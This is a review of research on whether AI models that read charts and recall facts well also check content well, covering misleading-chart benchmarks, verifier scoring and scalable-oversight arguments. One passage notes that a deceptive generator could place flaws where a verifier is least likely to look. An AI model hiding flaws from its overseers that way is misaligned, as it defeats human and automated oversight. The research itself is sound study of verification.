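# Whether AI models that read and produce content well also check it well

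## Background: reading, producing and checking

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, and often images, to answer questions and write documents and programs. People also use them to check work, including by grading answers, reviewing manuscripts and code, and looking for errors in other models' work. They usually assume that a model that reads and writes well in a field will also judge work in that field well. Researchers have tested this assumption in several fields, and it holds better in some than in others.

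*LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Flash read charts and spot misleading ones. Newer versions have since replaced all three models. Each model read a share off a pie chart correctly in all 120 attempts, while members of the public get a comparable question right about 72% of the time. The researchers then showed the models other charts with a list of ways a chart can mislead, and asked which applied. On pie charts with deceptive labels, all three models typically scored at or near zero. The two tests used different pie charts, so they don't compare reading and checking on the same image. Still, the models could evidently read pie charts, yet they usually missed this flaw even when asked to look for flaws.

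Extraction means getting stated or displayed information out of a source, such as reading a value off a chart. Production means creating content, such as an answer, a proof or a program. Scrutiny, or checking, means judging whether given content is correct, sound or honest, and finding what is wrong with it. The generator is the model that produces the content being checked, and the verifier is the model that checks it. In self-verification, the same model does both. In cross-family verification, the verifier comes from a different developer's line of models, or from a line with different training. An overseer is a model that judges or monitors the work of other models.

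Checking usually involves some reading or producing. A verifier that compares a caption with a chart has to read the chart. A verifier may also produce its own solution to a problem, to use as a reference answer against which it compares the candidate answer. Checking adds the comparison itself and the decision about whether something is wrong.

### Cued and uncued checks

A check is cued if someone tells the model to look for errors, and uncued if the model has to notice them on its own while doing another task. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a report and doesn't know that one of its figures is impossible, the check is uncued.

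*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested 15 models on questions with flawed premises. Most models seldom objected unprompted, but they objected much more often when explicitly told to check for errors. Newer models still have this problem. In *RPCBench* (2026), which covers requests for recommendations, 11 models noticed a flawed premise unprompted about 52% of the time on average, and the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 60% of the time. *Mis-prompt* (2025) divides the task into detecting that there is an error, identifying it, correcting it, and guiding the user. In *RPCBench*, models failed mostly at detection. Once they had noticed a flaw, they could usually locate it and choose a sensible response.

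Prompts can also cue checking more or less strongly. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) had two models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, review manuscripts that contained 145 verified errors. They detected 12.1% of the errors with a natural prompt and 22.2% with a prompt that stressed verification. Neither model was near the frontier in 2026, so the near doubling matters more than the low rates. Wording matters even when the whole task is to find errors. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) used an automatic search for better prompts, which raised accuracy at detecting errors in medical notes from 0.669 to 0.785 for GPT-5 and from 0.578 to 0.690 for the smaller Qwen3-32B. A weak result on a check may therefore come partly from the prompt. A rise in detected errors may also come with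 more false alarms, which a detection rate doesn't measure.

### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that skill at reading or producing predicts skill at checking can mean three different things.

The claim that models that read and produce content well also check it well can mean three things. It can mean that models that are better readers or producers are also better checkers, which someone assumes when they pick a verifier from a leaderboard of problem-solving scores. It can mean that a given model judges answers best on the problems it can solve itself, which matters to someone who has already chosen a verifier and wants to know which of its verdicts to trust. Or it can mean that training a model to solve problems better also improves its checking.

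Evidence for one of these claims does not establish another. Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 problems and correctly judges a candidate answer to 60 of them, and a second model solves 80 and correctly judges 80. The better solver is also the better checker. Yet the weaker model's 60 correct judgements could cover all 40 problems it fails to solve and only 20 of the 60 it solves, so that it checks worse on the problems it can solve. Conversely, every model might check best on the problems it can solve, but the strongest solver could still be a poor verifier overall because models differ greatly in how strictly they judge answers.

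Neither pattern shows whether training a model in one skill would improve the other. Models that differ in problem-solving usually also differ in size, data and age, and any of these could raise both skills. To find out, an experimenter has to train one skill and then measure the other.

### Three expectations

One expectation is that models with more general ability check better, because checking draws on the same knowledge as doing. A model cannot see that a plotted value is wrong unless it can read the plot, and it cannot find the bad step in a proof unless it can follow the good ones. A model that can solve a problem can also check an answer by working out its own and comparing the two. Before their experiment, Seto and colleagues expected the model with the lowest chart-reading score, Claude Opus 4.5, to be the worst at spotting misleaders. These are features of a chart that lead readers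 to a wrong conclusion, such as an inverted axis. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at spotting them, although its chart-reading score was too low because the scoring script had marked some correct readings as wrong.

A more hopeful view is that checking is easier than producing, so even a weaker model can do it. If so, people could use models they understand and trust to supervise more capable ones. Ordinary life supports this view, since reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and a customer can tell that a program is useful without being able to write it.

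The P versus NP problem is a mathematical form of the same intuition. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where finding the solution can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), which is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups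 to try. Checking a proposed list of 300 names only requires looking up each of its 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs.

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, but nobody had proved it as of early December 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related algebraic conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) then put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle much about language models. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P ≠ NP could hold while neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

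John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has a more basic objection. NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture is only that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy. His counterexample uses computer programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Anyone can write such a program, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

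One reply is that the person who asks for the program can refuse hard cases, either by accepting only programs that obviously halt or by demanding a proof and sending back any that is too hard to follow. People who delegate work do this all the time. Another reply is that a specific flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, even if it was very hard to find. One model could then search for flaws, and a weaker model or a person could confirm them.

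These replies have merit, but confirming that a flaw exists is a different task from confirming that none does. One working attack shows that a program is insecure, but showing that it is secure means ruling out every possible attack. A generator that aims to deceive can also put the flaw where the verifier is least likely to look. And reviewing a paper seems easy partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch everything. Much of the disagreement is about how much an overseer needs to catch. Review is worth having if it has a fair chance of catching each flaw, but that is not enough where one missed flaw would be a disaster.

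In principle, checking need never be harder than solving, because a verifier can ignore the proof it is given and solve the problem itself. This is why every problem in P is also in NP. But this does not help a verifier that is too weak to solve the problem, and the hope was that weaker models could do the checking.

The remaining expectation is that checking is partly a separate skill. The best argument for it comes from models that miss a flaw in an ordinary request but catch it when told to look. They had the necessary knowledge, so they lacked something else, perhaps a readiness to doubt what the user had supplied. Seto and colleagues suggest that agreeableness, which makes models cooperative, may harm them on tasks where truth matters more than satisfying the user. Verifiers may also differ in strictness, so that two with the same knowledge need different amounts of doubt before they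 reject an answer. Finally, a verifier has to follow someone else's method, while a producer can choose one it knows. The verifier may also meet mistakes that it would never make itself.

These expectations overlap, but they lead to different choices of verifier. If general ability matters most, the best solver is the best choice. If checking is easier than producing, a weaker, cheaper model may be good enough. If checking is partly a separate skill, the only way to identify a good verifier is to test checking directly.

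### An early comparison of the skills

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to compare how well a model produces answers with how well it checks them. They asked whether a model should be expected to find flaws in its own answers. A model that understood the flaws could perhaps have avoided them, but recognising an error may be easier than avoiding it.

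The researchers trained five models of differing capability, mainly on summarising one aspect of a passage. Each model also learned to judge whether a summary had a flaw and to write a critique naming the flaw. In one example, a narrator describes life under a quiet king, who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting is a video game. Because each model learned these tasks together, the researchers expected that if it could detect a mistake when summarising, it could also detect that mistake when critiquing.

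To put the skills on one scale, Saunders and colleagues measured how good an answer each skill could deliver:

- Generation (G) is the average quality of a single answer.
- Discrimination (D) is the quality of the answer that the model picks from two of its own, using its judgement of whether each has a flaw.
- Critique (C) is the quality of the answer that wins when the model writes a critique of each and a human rates how severe the valid criticisms are.

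The GD gap is the amount by which D exceeds G, which is what the model gains by choosing between its own answers. The GC gap is the same gain when critiques guide the choice. The CD gap is the amount by which D exceeds C, and a positive one suggests that a model can tell that an answer is poor without being able to explain why. One measure of quality was the rate at which the chosen answer beats an ordinary one. With two answers to choose from, this rate cannot exceed 75%. Half the time the chosen answer and the ordinary one are the same, which counts as half a win, and a perfect judge's choice wins the other half, so the maximum is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1.

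The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model could not do the task at all, so the models could to some extent tell their better answers from their worse ones. The CD gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver assigns true or false to each variable to satisfy a formula, but negative for addition and reading comprehension questions. For summaries it stayed about the same size as the models grew more capable, which Saunders and colleagues took as a sign that even large models have relevant knowledge that they do not express as critiques. They also suggested that part of the gap might arise because a model recognises from the style which human wrote a summary and guesses that this person's summaries tend to be poor, without detecting any flaw.

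*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) later found a similar separation inside a model. The study trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to flag the model's arithmetic mistakes. The probe correctly flagged 178 errors in multi-step problems. With the best prompts for revisiting the flagged steps, the model corrected 21 of those errors (11.8%). So a classifier could extract information from the model that the model itself mostly failed to use, though such a probe may partly detect that a sum is hard rather than that the answer is wrong.

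The 2022 results suggest that models get better at checking as their general ability improves. More capable models were better at critiquing their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. The pattern was less clear on the artificial tasks, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to regard it as a fundamental trend. When people wrote summaries with a deliberate, hidden flaw, other people found that flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with critiques from a model. This is good evidence that model critiques help people, but it is also a reason for caution about every result that treats unaided human judgement as the truth. Saunders and colleagues also warn that evaluating an answer is not always easier than producing one. For example, judging a plan to solve climate change may raise complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on the effects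 of climate change.

### Scoring a verifier

Saunders and colleagues had the models choose between two answers partly because plain accuracy is a poor way to compare verifiers that judge answers of different quality. Human judges found fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries free of flaws, against more than 30% of the best models'. A verifier with no skill that called every summary flawed would therefore be right more than 85% of the time on the weakest models' summaries and less than 70% of the time on the best models'.

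The usual remedy is to score correct and flawed items separately. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct items that the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed items that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, (TPR + TNR) / 2. Raw accuracy also depends on the share *p* of items that are correct, since it equals *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × TNR.

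Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right. A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 80% on raw accuracy and 50% on balanced accuracy. A verifier with a TPR of 0.85 and a TNR of 0.70 accepts 68 of the 80 right solutions and rejects 14 of the 20 flawed ones. Its raw accuracy is 82%, only 2 points above accepting everything, and its balanced accuracy is 77.5%.

Verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can also differ in how many flawed solutions they accept. In the example above, the verifier with a TPR of 0.85 has a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. A verifier that accepts every right solution but rejects only 55% of the flawed ones has the same score, yet it accepts 50% more flawed solutions. The usefulness of a verdict also depends on how many of the solutions are right. The first verifier accepts 74 solutions, of which 6 are flawed. If only 20 of the 100 solutions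 had been right, it would have accepted 17 right solutions and 24 flawed ones, so most of what it approved would have been wrong, with balanced accuracy unchanged. For oversight, it is best to look at the TPR, the TNR and how often the generator is right.

The phrase "generation-verification gap" has several incompatible senses. It can mean how much harder a task's solutions are to find than to check, as in P versus NP. It can also mean the difference between a model's scores at producing and at checking, but these scores are hard to compare because blindly accepting every answer scores 50% on balanced accuracy, while blindly guessing at a hard problem scores close to zero. Or it can mean the improvement a model gets by selecting among its own answers, as in the GD gap and a later formal definition by Song and colleagues. A model that solves every problem has no gap in this last sense, even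 if it is also a perfect verifier, because selection can't improve its results.

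## Reading charts and spotting misleading ones

Suppose a line chart shows how many patients a hospital treated for an infection each year. The number rose from 20 in 2020 to 60 in 2024, but the designer inverted the vertical axis, with 0 at the top and 80 at the bottom, so the line slopes downwards. To find the value for 2022, a reader locates that year on the horizontal axis, moves vertically to the line, then goes across to the vertical axis and reads off the number. This works just as well with the axis inverted, provided the reader goes by the printed numbers.

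Noticing that the chart misleads takes more than reading it. The reader has to see that the numbers on the vertical axis increase downwards, and realise that most people will glance at the falling line and conclude that infections fell. The reader also has to judge whether the design has a good reason. For example, charts of ocean depth often put zero at the top without misleading readers.

A question such as "Did infections rise or fall?" lies between these tasks. A model can answer it correctly by comparing the values for 2020 and 2024, without noticing anything odd about the axis, but will get it wrong if it goes by the slope. Researchers have tested models on all three tasks, and the results depend heavily on which one they used.

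### The reading test

Seto and colleagues based their chart-reading test on the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), a set of 53 multiple-choice questions written for people. The questions cover 12 types of chart and involve tasks such as reading a single value, finding the highest value or identifying a trend. The researchers drew new charts and wrote new questions on the same pattern, so that models could not answer from memory of the published test. Each model answered every question 120 times, with the answer options in varying order, for a total of 6,360 answers per model.

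Gemini 3 Flash answered 93.7% correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 79.9%. Gemini and GPT did better than the general public on 47 of the 53 questions, and Claude on 40. The models had improved quickly. On an earlier adaptation of the test, GPT-4 and an older Gemini model did worse than people on most questions, and GPT-4 got none of the pie chart questions right.

On some questions, the models do much worse than people, which the averages don't show. When asked to read a single value from a scatterplot, 85% of people answer correctly, but GPT-5.2 did so in 33% of trials, Gemini in 7% and Claude in none. Nearly everyone can find the highest point in a stacked area chart, which plots several series on top of one another, but Gemini found it 35% of the time, and GPT-5.2 and Claude never did.

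### Naming the misleader

Seto and colleagues tested checking on 2,855 misleading charts from *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025), by Chen, Song and colleagues, each built around one known misleader. Seto and colleagues also made 285 corrected charts by editing the misleader out. They gave the model a list of all the misleaders with definitions and asked it to name every one that applied, or to return an empty list if none did. This check is strongly cued, since the prompt includes both what to look for and the possible answers.

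The main score was the Jaccard index, which is the number of right labels the model gave divided by the number of different labels in the right set and the model's set combined. A misleading chart has only one right label, so a model scores 1 for giving that label alone, 1/2 for giving it with one wrong label, 1/3 for giving it with two wrong labels, and 0 for leaving it out. On a corrected chart, it scores 1 for an empty list and 0 for anything else.

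The misleading charts fell into 57 combinations of misleader and chart type, with about 50 charts in each. A median score of 0 for a combination means the model failed to name the right misleader on at least half of the charts in that combination. A median of 1 means it named only the right one on at least half.

| Model | Reading score | Combinations with median 0 | Combinations with median 1 | False labels per misleading chart | False labels per corrected chart |
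|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.9% | 20 | 21 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 91.1% | 17 | 6 | 1.53 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.7% | 10 | 2 | 1.82 | 2.19 |

All three models did badly on seven of the combinations, with medians at or near zero, and there was no combination on which all three did well. The seven all involved area, bar, line or pie charts, such as line charts that show only a favourable part of the data and bar charts that combine data in a way that hides the real pattern. Of these four familiar chart types, only line charts were easier than average to check, though the researchers had expected all four to be the easiest.

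The last column of the table is the number of false labels on corrected charts (250 for Claude, 418 for GPT-5.2 and 625 for Gemini) divided by the number of those charts, 285. Since one chart can receive several labels, these figures don't give the TPR, which here would be the share of sound charts that the model accepted. Claude gave only 250 false labels, so it must have accepted at least 35 of the 285 charts. The other two models gave more false labels than there were charts, so their counts set no such minimum.

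More worryingly, the models attached about as many false labels to corrected charts as to misleading ones. If they named a misleader only when they detected a real problem, they should have given the corrected charts very few labels. But some of the false labels are debatable. The most common one overall was that the text or graphics were too small, which is partly a matter of taste. Claude's most common false label was cherry-picking, which is hard to confirm or rule out from an image because the evidence is in data the chart leaves out.

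### Whether the weakest reader was the best checker

Claude scored lowest at reading charts and highest at naming misleaders, but the marking script made its reading score too low. The prompt asked for just the letter of the answer, and Claude tended to discuss every option by letter first, so the script could mark a correct reply wrong. Claude's scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the two skills are separate.

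Other results from the same study suggest that this happened often. On a question about reading a value from a line chart, Claude was right in all 120 trials. When the researchers added a worked example to the prompt, its score on that question fell to zero over 48 trials. The example is unlikely to have made the model unable to read a line chart. Claude's overall score fell to 57% with the example, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini both scored above 93%.

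Claude's 79.9% is therefore best read as a minimum. Claude would match GPT-5.2 if about 56% of its answers marked wrong were actually right, and Gemini if about 69% were. Seto and colleagues do not report how many right answers were marked wrong, so nobody can tell from the study which model read best.

The ranking of checkers is also open to question, because it depends on the scoring. The Jaccard index penalises extra labels. A model that named the right misleader on every chart but always added two wrong ones would average only 0.33, even though it never missed a flaw. A model that named exactly the right one on 40% of charts and a wrong one on the rest would average 0.40. The real results lean the same way. Gemini had a median of zero on only 10 combinations, against Claude's 20, so there were more kinds of flaw it usually caught, but Claude's labels were much more trustworthy. Someone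 who can quickly check each label might prefer Gemini, while someone who has to act on them unchecked would prefer Claude.

Finally, the comparison included only three models. If reading and checking were unrelated, the weakest reader would still be the best checker one time in three.

Excellent reading is not enough for good checking, but the reversal does not show that better readers check worse, or even that the two skills are unrelated across models. GPT-5.2 answered all 16 questions about area, bar, line and pie charts correctly in every one of 1,920 trials, and the marking problem cannot have inflated that result. Yet its median score was at or near zero on seven kinds of flaw in those same four chart types, even when it was given the list of possible flaws.

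### Questions that set a trap

Chen and colleagues originally used their charts for a different test. They asked models multiple-choice questions about the data, each with one right answer, one answer that a misled reader would give, and other wrong answers. The best of the 16 models, all from early 2025 or before, was InternVL2.5-78B, which scored 48.0%. Guessing would give about 25%. People averaged 39% on CALVI, an earlier test of misleading charts.

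Because the trap has its own answer option, the test can distinguish a model that is confused by a chart from one that is deceived by it. On charts with reversed scales, like the inverted axis in the hospital example, the models averaged 24.5% correct, which is about what guessing would produce. But they chose the trap answer 66.9% of the time, and guessing would lead to it only about a quarter of the time. The models had evidently taken from the chart the false impression that its design creates.

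Reversed scales were also among the misleaders that the newer models in Seto and colleagues' study named best. They had the largest positive effect of any misleader in the study's statistical model, mostly because of Claude. This flaw fooled most of the earlier models in a trap question, but it was relatively easy for at least one later model to name from a list. The later models were better in general and had also been told to look for a flaw, so comparing the two studies cannot separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of better models.

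Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, gave 18 models a similar test. The models averaged 25.6% on 143 misleading charts, the same as random guessing. They scored 23.4 points higher on sound charts from similar sources, and 54 points higher on ChartQA, a widely used test of chart reading. Their score on charts with inverted axes was typical, at 27.4%. They did somewhat better on real charts from the news and social media, averaging 33.5%. The researchers suspect the models had learned some of the facts in training and could answer without the chart, which would not help with recent data.

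People also do worse on misleading charts. On CALVI, they answer 80% of questions about sound charts correctly and 39% about misleading ones, while the models in this study averaged 51% and 24%. But people and models struggle with different misleading designs. On charts that exaggerate differences by drawing values as areas, people got 91.5% right and the models 5.6%. On charts with two different vertical axes, people got 16.1% right and the models 35.4%. People and models may therefore catch some of each other's errors when they check each other's work on charts.

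The study also gives a hint about whether models that read charts better are harder to mislead. The two models that did best on the misleading charts from CALVI came second and third from the bottom on ChartQA. But these models read charts poorly by later standards, and a model that gets half the questions about sound charts wrong may fail on misleading ones just because it can't read them. Finding out whether models also lack some other skill needed for misleading charts would require testing ones that read better.

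### When nobody mentions a flaw

People who show a chart to a model rarely list its possible flaws. Panda (2026), in *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging*, gave GPT-5.2 ten charts with known flaws and asked it to rate how attractive and readable they were, without saying that anything was wrong. GPT-5.2 gave one chart the top mark on all five attractiveness questions, and gave another sixes and one seven, out of seven, for readability. It rated other charts poorly, including one that scored almost nothing for readability.

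This is thin evidence about checking, because there were only ten charts, with no sound ones for comparison, and the model answered the questions it was asked. A chart with an inverted axis can be attractive and very easy to read, which can make it more misleading. A high quality rating from a model therefore does not mean that the model has checked whether the chart is misleading.

*When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger uncued test. A web agent is a model that operates a browser for a user. In each of 140 tasks, the agent opened a page with a chart, used the chart to choose an option on a form, and submitted the form. For example, it might have to send the region with the highest value for priority review. Each task had two versions, identical except that one had a misleading chart and the other a sound one. One option on the form matched the data,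 one matched the false impression given by the misleading chart, and one was irrelevant. In 19 tasks, the misleading chart had a reversed or otherwise unconventional scale.

The 13 models completed 77.4% of the tasks with sound charts and 43.2% with misleading ones. When a misleading chart replaced the sound one and nothing else changed, the models failed 48.9% of the tasks they could do with the sound chart, and in 89% of those failures they chose the option that the misleading chart suggested. These models read charts much better than those of early 2025, so poor reading in general cannot explain the drop. A model could still have found the correct answer from each misleading chart by reading the printed numbers carefully.

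Li and colleagues' results for 13 models provide another test of whether better chart readers are harder to mislead. They compared each model's success rate on sound charts with the share of those successes it kept when the chart was misleading. The correlation was −0.07, essentially zero. Correlating the raw success rates on the two versions instead gives 0.16. With so few models, the first result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the data are evidence against a very close link between the skills but do not rule out a moderate one.

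Comparisons like this can also mislead, as one pair of models shows. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest success rate with sound charts, at 60.7% against 83.6% for GPT-5.5, but it did better than GPT-5.5 with misleading charts, at 45.0% against 36.4%. This apparent reversal does not come from a faulty marking script, but Haiku completed about 11% of the tasks only in the misleading version, and some of those successes were probably luck because there were so few options to choose from. If a model has to complete both versions to get credit, both models score 34.3%, so GPT-5.5's 23-point lead with sound charts gave it no advantage on this stricter measure.

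Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the most robust models in the test, completing 54.3% and 51.4% of the tasks with misleading charts. They were also among the best with sound charts. Newer versions did not always handle misleading charts better. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse with them than GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 was worse than Opus 4.6, although both newer models were better with sound charts.

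### How much a warning helps

Models that overlook a false premise in a question often catch it when told to check for errors, but a similar instruction helped only slightly overall with misleading charts. Li and colleagues warned six models that the chart might mislead and told them to verify its axes, scales and labels. Success with misleading charts rose only from 40.8% to 45.6%, still far below the 76.4% the models achieved with sound charts. GPT-5.5 improved a lot, while some others got worse.

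The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 a seven-point procedure for verifying charts, which told it, for example, to trust printed numbers over the size or slope of what it saw. It completed 60 of the 140 misleading tasks with the procedure and 57 without. It succeeded at 20 tasks that it had failed before, but failed 17 that it had completed. This pattern would be expected if the procedure mostly changed the model's choices without improving them.

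Real charts from social media are hard for models to judge, even when the prompt raises the possibility of a flaw. In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) showed 16 models 2,336 tweets about COVID-19, each with a chart. Earlier researchers had classed half of them as misleading. Blasilli and Angelini describe the models' judgements as unprompted, but the prompt said that the chart "may or may not be misleading" and asked the model to decide, so this was a cued check, though without a list of flaws to choose from.

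The researchers scored the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the right labels and 0 for chance. When half the charts are misleading, the coefficient equals (TPR + TNR − 1) / √(1 − (TPR − TNR)²), where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Because the square root is at most 1, balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is at most (1 + the coefficient) / 2. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.231 and the weakest 0.041, so their balanced accuracies were at most 62% and 52%. The models also gave similar kinds of reasons for calling a chart misleading whether or not it was, which is consistent with the false labels on Seto and colleagues' corrected charts.

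The task is hard partly because many of these tweets mislead through their reasoning, for instance by comparing only the countries that suit the argument, and whether that counts as misleading is partly a matter of opinion. A score near chance therefore does not necessarily mean that the models misread the charts. There was some sign that general ability helps. Larger models did better in one of the two experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between size and score among the 15 models of known size, but the trend in the other experiment was not statistically significant. Blasilli and Angelini also mention a 2025 comparison by Pandey and Ottley, in which models spotted misleading charts with only 30% accuracy. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models of that time could not read charts reliably either.

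A warning helps less with charts than with false premises, probably because a model can often already identify a false premise and only needs a prompt to mention it, whereas a model warned about a chart still has to find what is wrong. Chen and colleagues investigated this by splitting the task into stages. The model first marked suspicious regions of the chart using a checklist of places where errors are common, much like the rubrics that improve checking in other tasks. It then answered the question using both the marked and the original chart. This raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from 34.4% to 42.7%, but it added less than a point to the best model's score and made one of the smallest models much worse.

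The researchers found that the model had marked the wrong region in more than half of the remaining failures. Even when it marked the right region and explained the flaw, it answered about a third of the questions incorrectly. Noticing a flaw and reading the data correctly are separate steps, and a model can fail at either.

### Extracting the data first

In the most effective remedy so far, tested by Tonglet and colleagues, a model copies the chart's data into a table, and a text-only model then answers the question from the table without seeing the chart. This raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15.4 to 19.6 points, depending on which model made the table.

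The hospital chart shows why this works. A correct table lists 20 patients for 2020 and 60 for 2024, without the chart's slope or inverted axis, so a model that reads the table will answer that infections rose. A table also leaves out an axis that starts well above zero to make small differences look large, and a caption in the chart that contradicts the numbers.

Removing the chart also matters. When the researchers gave the model the table but left the chart in view, accuracy did not improve significantly. Supplying only the axis values did not help either, nor did warning the model about the specific misleader. The models seem to have kept relying on the chart even when they had the right numbers.

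Sometimes a model does this kind of extraction on its own. In one task that Li and colleagues describe, the agent had to find a city's largest source of water, and the chart made groundwater look the largest. Claude Opus 4.7 first selected groundwater, then wrote out the figures (41.2% for surface water and 29.8% for groundwater) and changed its choice. Reading the values gave the model a reference answer to compare with its first impression. The researchers picked this case by hand, so it isn't evidence of how often such recoveries happen.

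Some flaws in a chart carry over into a table made from it, such as a confusing order of categories or missing information about uncertainty. The table also lacks any data that the chart's author left out, so it doesn't help against cherry-picking. Even when a model answers correctly from the table, the user learns only that infections rose, not that the chart was designed to suggest the opposite. To detect the deception, a model would have to compare the data in the table with the impression the chart gives.

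The method also depends on accurate extraction. For two of the three models that Tonglet and colleagues tested, it significantly lowered accuracy on sound charts, by up to 8.5 points, mainly because the extracted tables contained errors or left out information. The researchers also compared the tables extracted from 56 pairs of charts, each pair showing the same data in one sound and one misleading chart. The two tables should have been identical, but they matched perfectly in only 4 pairs and partly in another 13 or 14. The misleading features apparently interfered with reading the data as well as interpreting it.

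Another option is to replace the chart with a redrawn one. A model writes code that plots the extracted table with a standard program's default settings, which don't invert axes or space the marks on them unevenly. Two of the three models improved significantly, though by less than with the table alone, and none became significantly worse on sound charts. All three models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Newer models that read better might make fewer errors in the tables and benefit more. Where the original data are available, models don't need to reconstruct them, and Seto and colleagues suggest using models to compare charts directly with their data.

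### Charts that models still misread

Extraction can support checking only to the extent that it is reliable. The high scores on VLAT come from multiple-choice questions about common types of chart. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 charts of the kind that doctors, engineers and traders use, such as survival curves and wind maps. Professionals wrote the questions, three other experts verified each one, and the models had to answer without being given options. For values that a reader has to estimate, the experts set a range of accepted answers.

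In July 2026 the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning effort, answered 45.0% of the questions correctly. The other 29 combinations of model and settings scored between 9.0% and 39.5%. Frontier models score 80–90% on several older chart tests. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one frontier model had failed it. They also allowed no tools, so models could not zoom in on part of a chart the way a person would.

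These mistakes would matter if the models were used as verifiers. On a flow diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones, so none could have caught a report that omitted them. On a growth chart, one model followed the right curve but read a girl's height as 101.5 cm, when the answer was 101.0 and the experts accepted 100 to 101. As a verifier, that model might have rejected a correct report. On an engineering chart, models extended a curve beyond the range where it applies instead of following the professional convention of using its lowest plotted value.

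Asking a model to think for longer only partly solves the problem. Higher reasoning effort raised the score in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of 4.5 points over all 12. But Garre and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that a model often kept its first misreading and reasoned from it at length without looking at the chart again. The rest of the reasoning was usually sound, so anyone who reviews it without the chart can easily miss the error.

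Seven of these models also took part in the web agent test, where their reading scores were again a poor guide to how well they handled misleading charts. GPT-5.5 at its default setting answered 28.5% of the professional questions correctly, compared with 11.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 completed 54.3% of the agent tasks with misleading charts, compared with 36.4% for GPT-5.5. A model can be good at both, since GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest reading score of the seven and came second with misleading charts.

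## Recalling facts and verifying factual claims

While a misleading chart usually contains the numbers that show it is misleading, a verifier checking a false sentence usually has to get the truth from memory or another source. For example, one language model answered a question by claiming that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, which is false. Another model could use what it knows about ambulance charges in Japan, or a source about them, in three different tasks.

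In recall, someone asks what it costs to call an ambulance in Japan, and the model must produce the answer. In recognition, someone asks whether it is true that calling one there normally costs money, and the model judges the claim from memory. It can recall the answer and compare it with the claim, or it can rely on how familiar or plausible the claim seems. This claim may seem plausible because many countries do charge. In evidence-based checking, the model receives the claim together with a source, such as a government page on ambulance charges. It has to find and read the relevant sentence, compare it with the claim, and judge whether it is enough to confirm or refute the claim. This requires no prior knowledge of Japanese ambulances, though what the model learned in training can still influence its verdict.

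Recognition looks like the easiest of these. People often recognise a name they could not have recalled. To recall a fact, a model has to pick the right words from its whole vocabulary, while a verdict can be a single word. But a yes-or-no question is also easier to get right by luck.

### How training builds recall and recognition

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured both skills over the course of training. Nobody can tell how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so they invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten differently worded sentences for each. They trained eight open models on these sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. At intervals they tested recall by asking,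 for example, what cures the disease, and recognition by asking whether Hoibalbali cures it. They asked each recognition question twice, once whether the answer was correct and once whether it was incorrect, so that a tendency to agree would not raise a model's score.

In all eight models, recognition developed before recall. For a while, a model could recognise facts well above chance but recall almost none of them. Recall usually caught up with more training, although it never did in the smaller Phi-4. The training loss, the error measure developers normally watch, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

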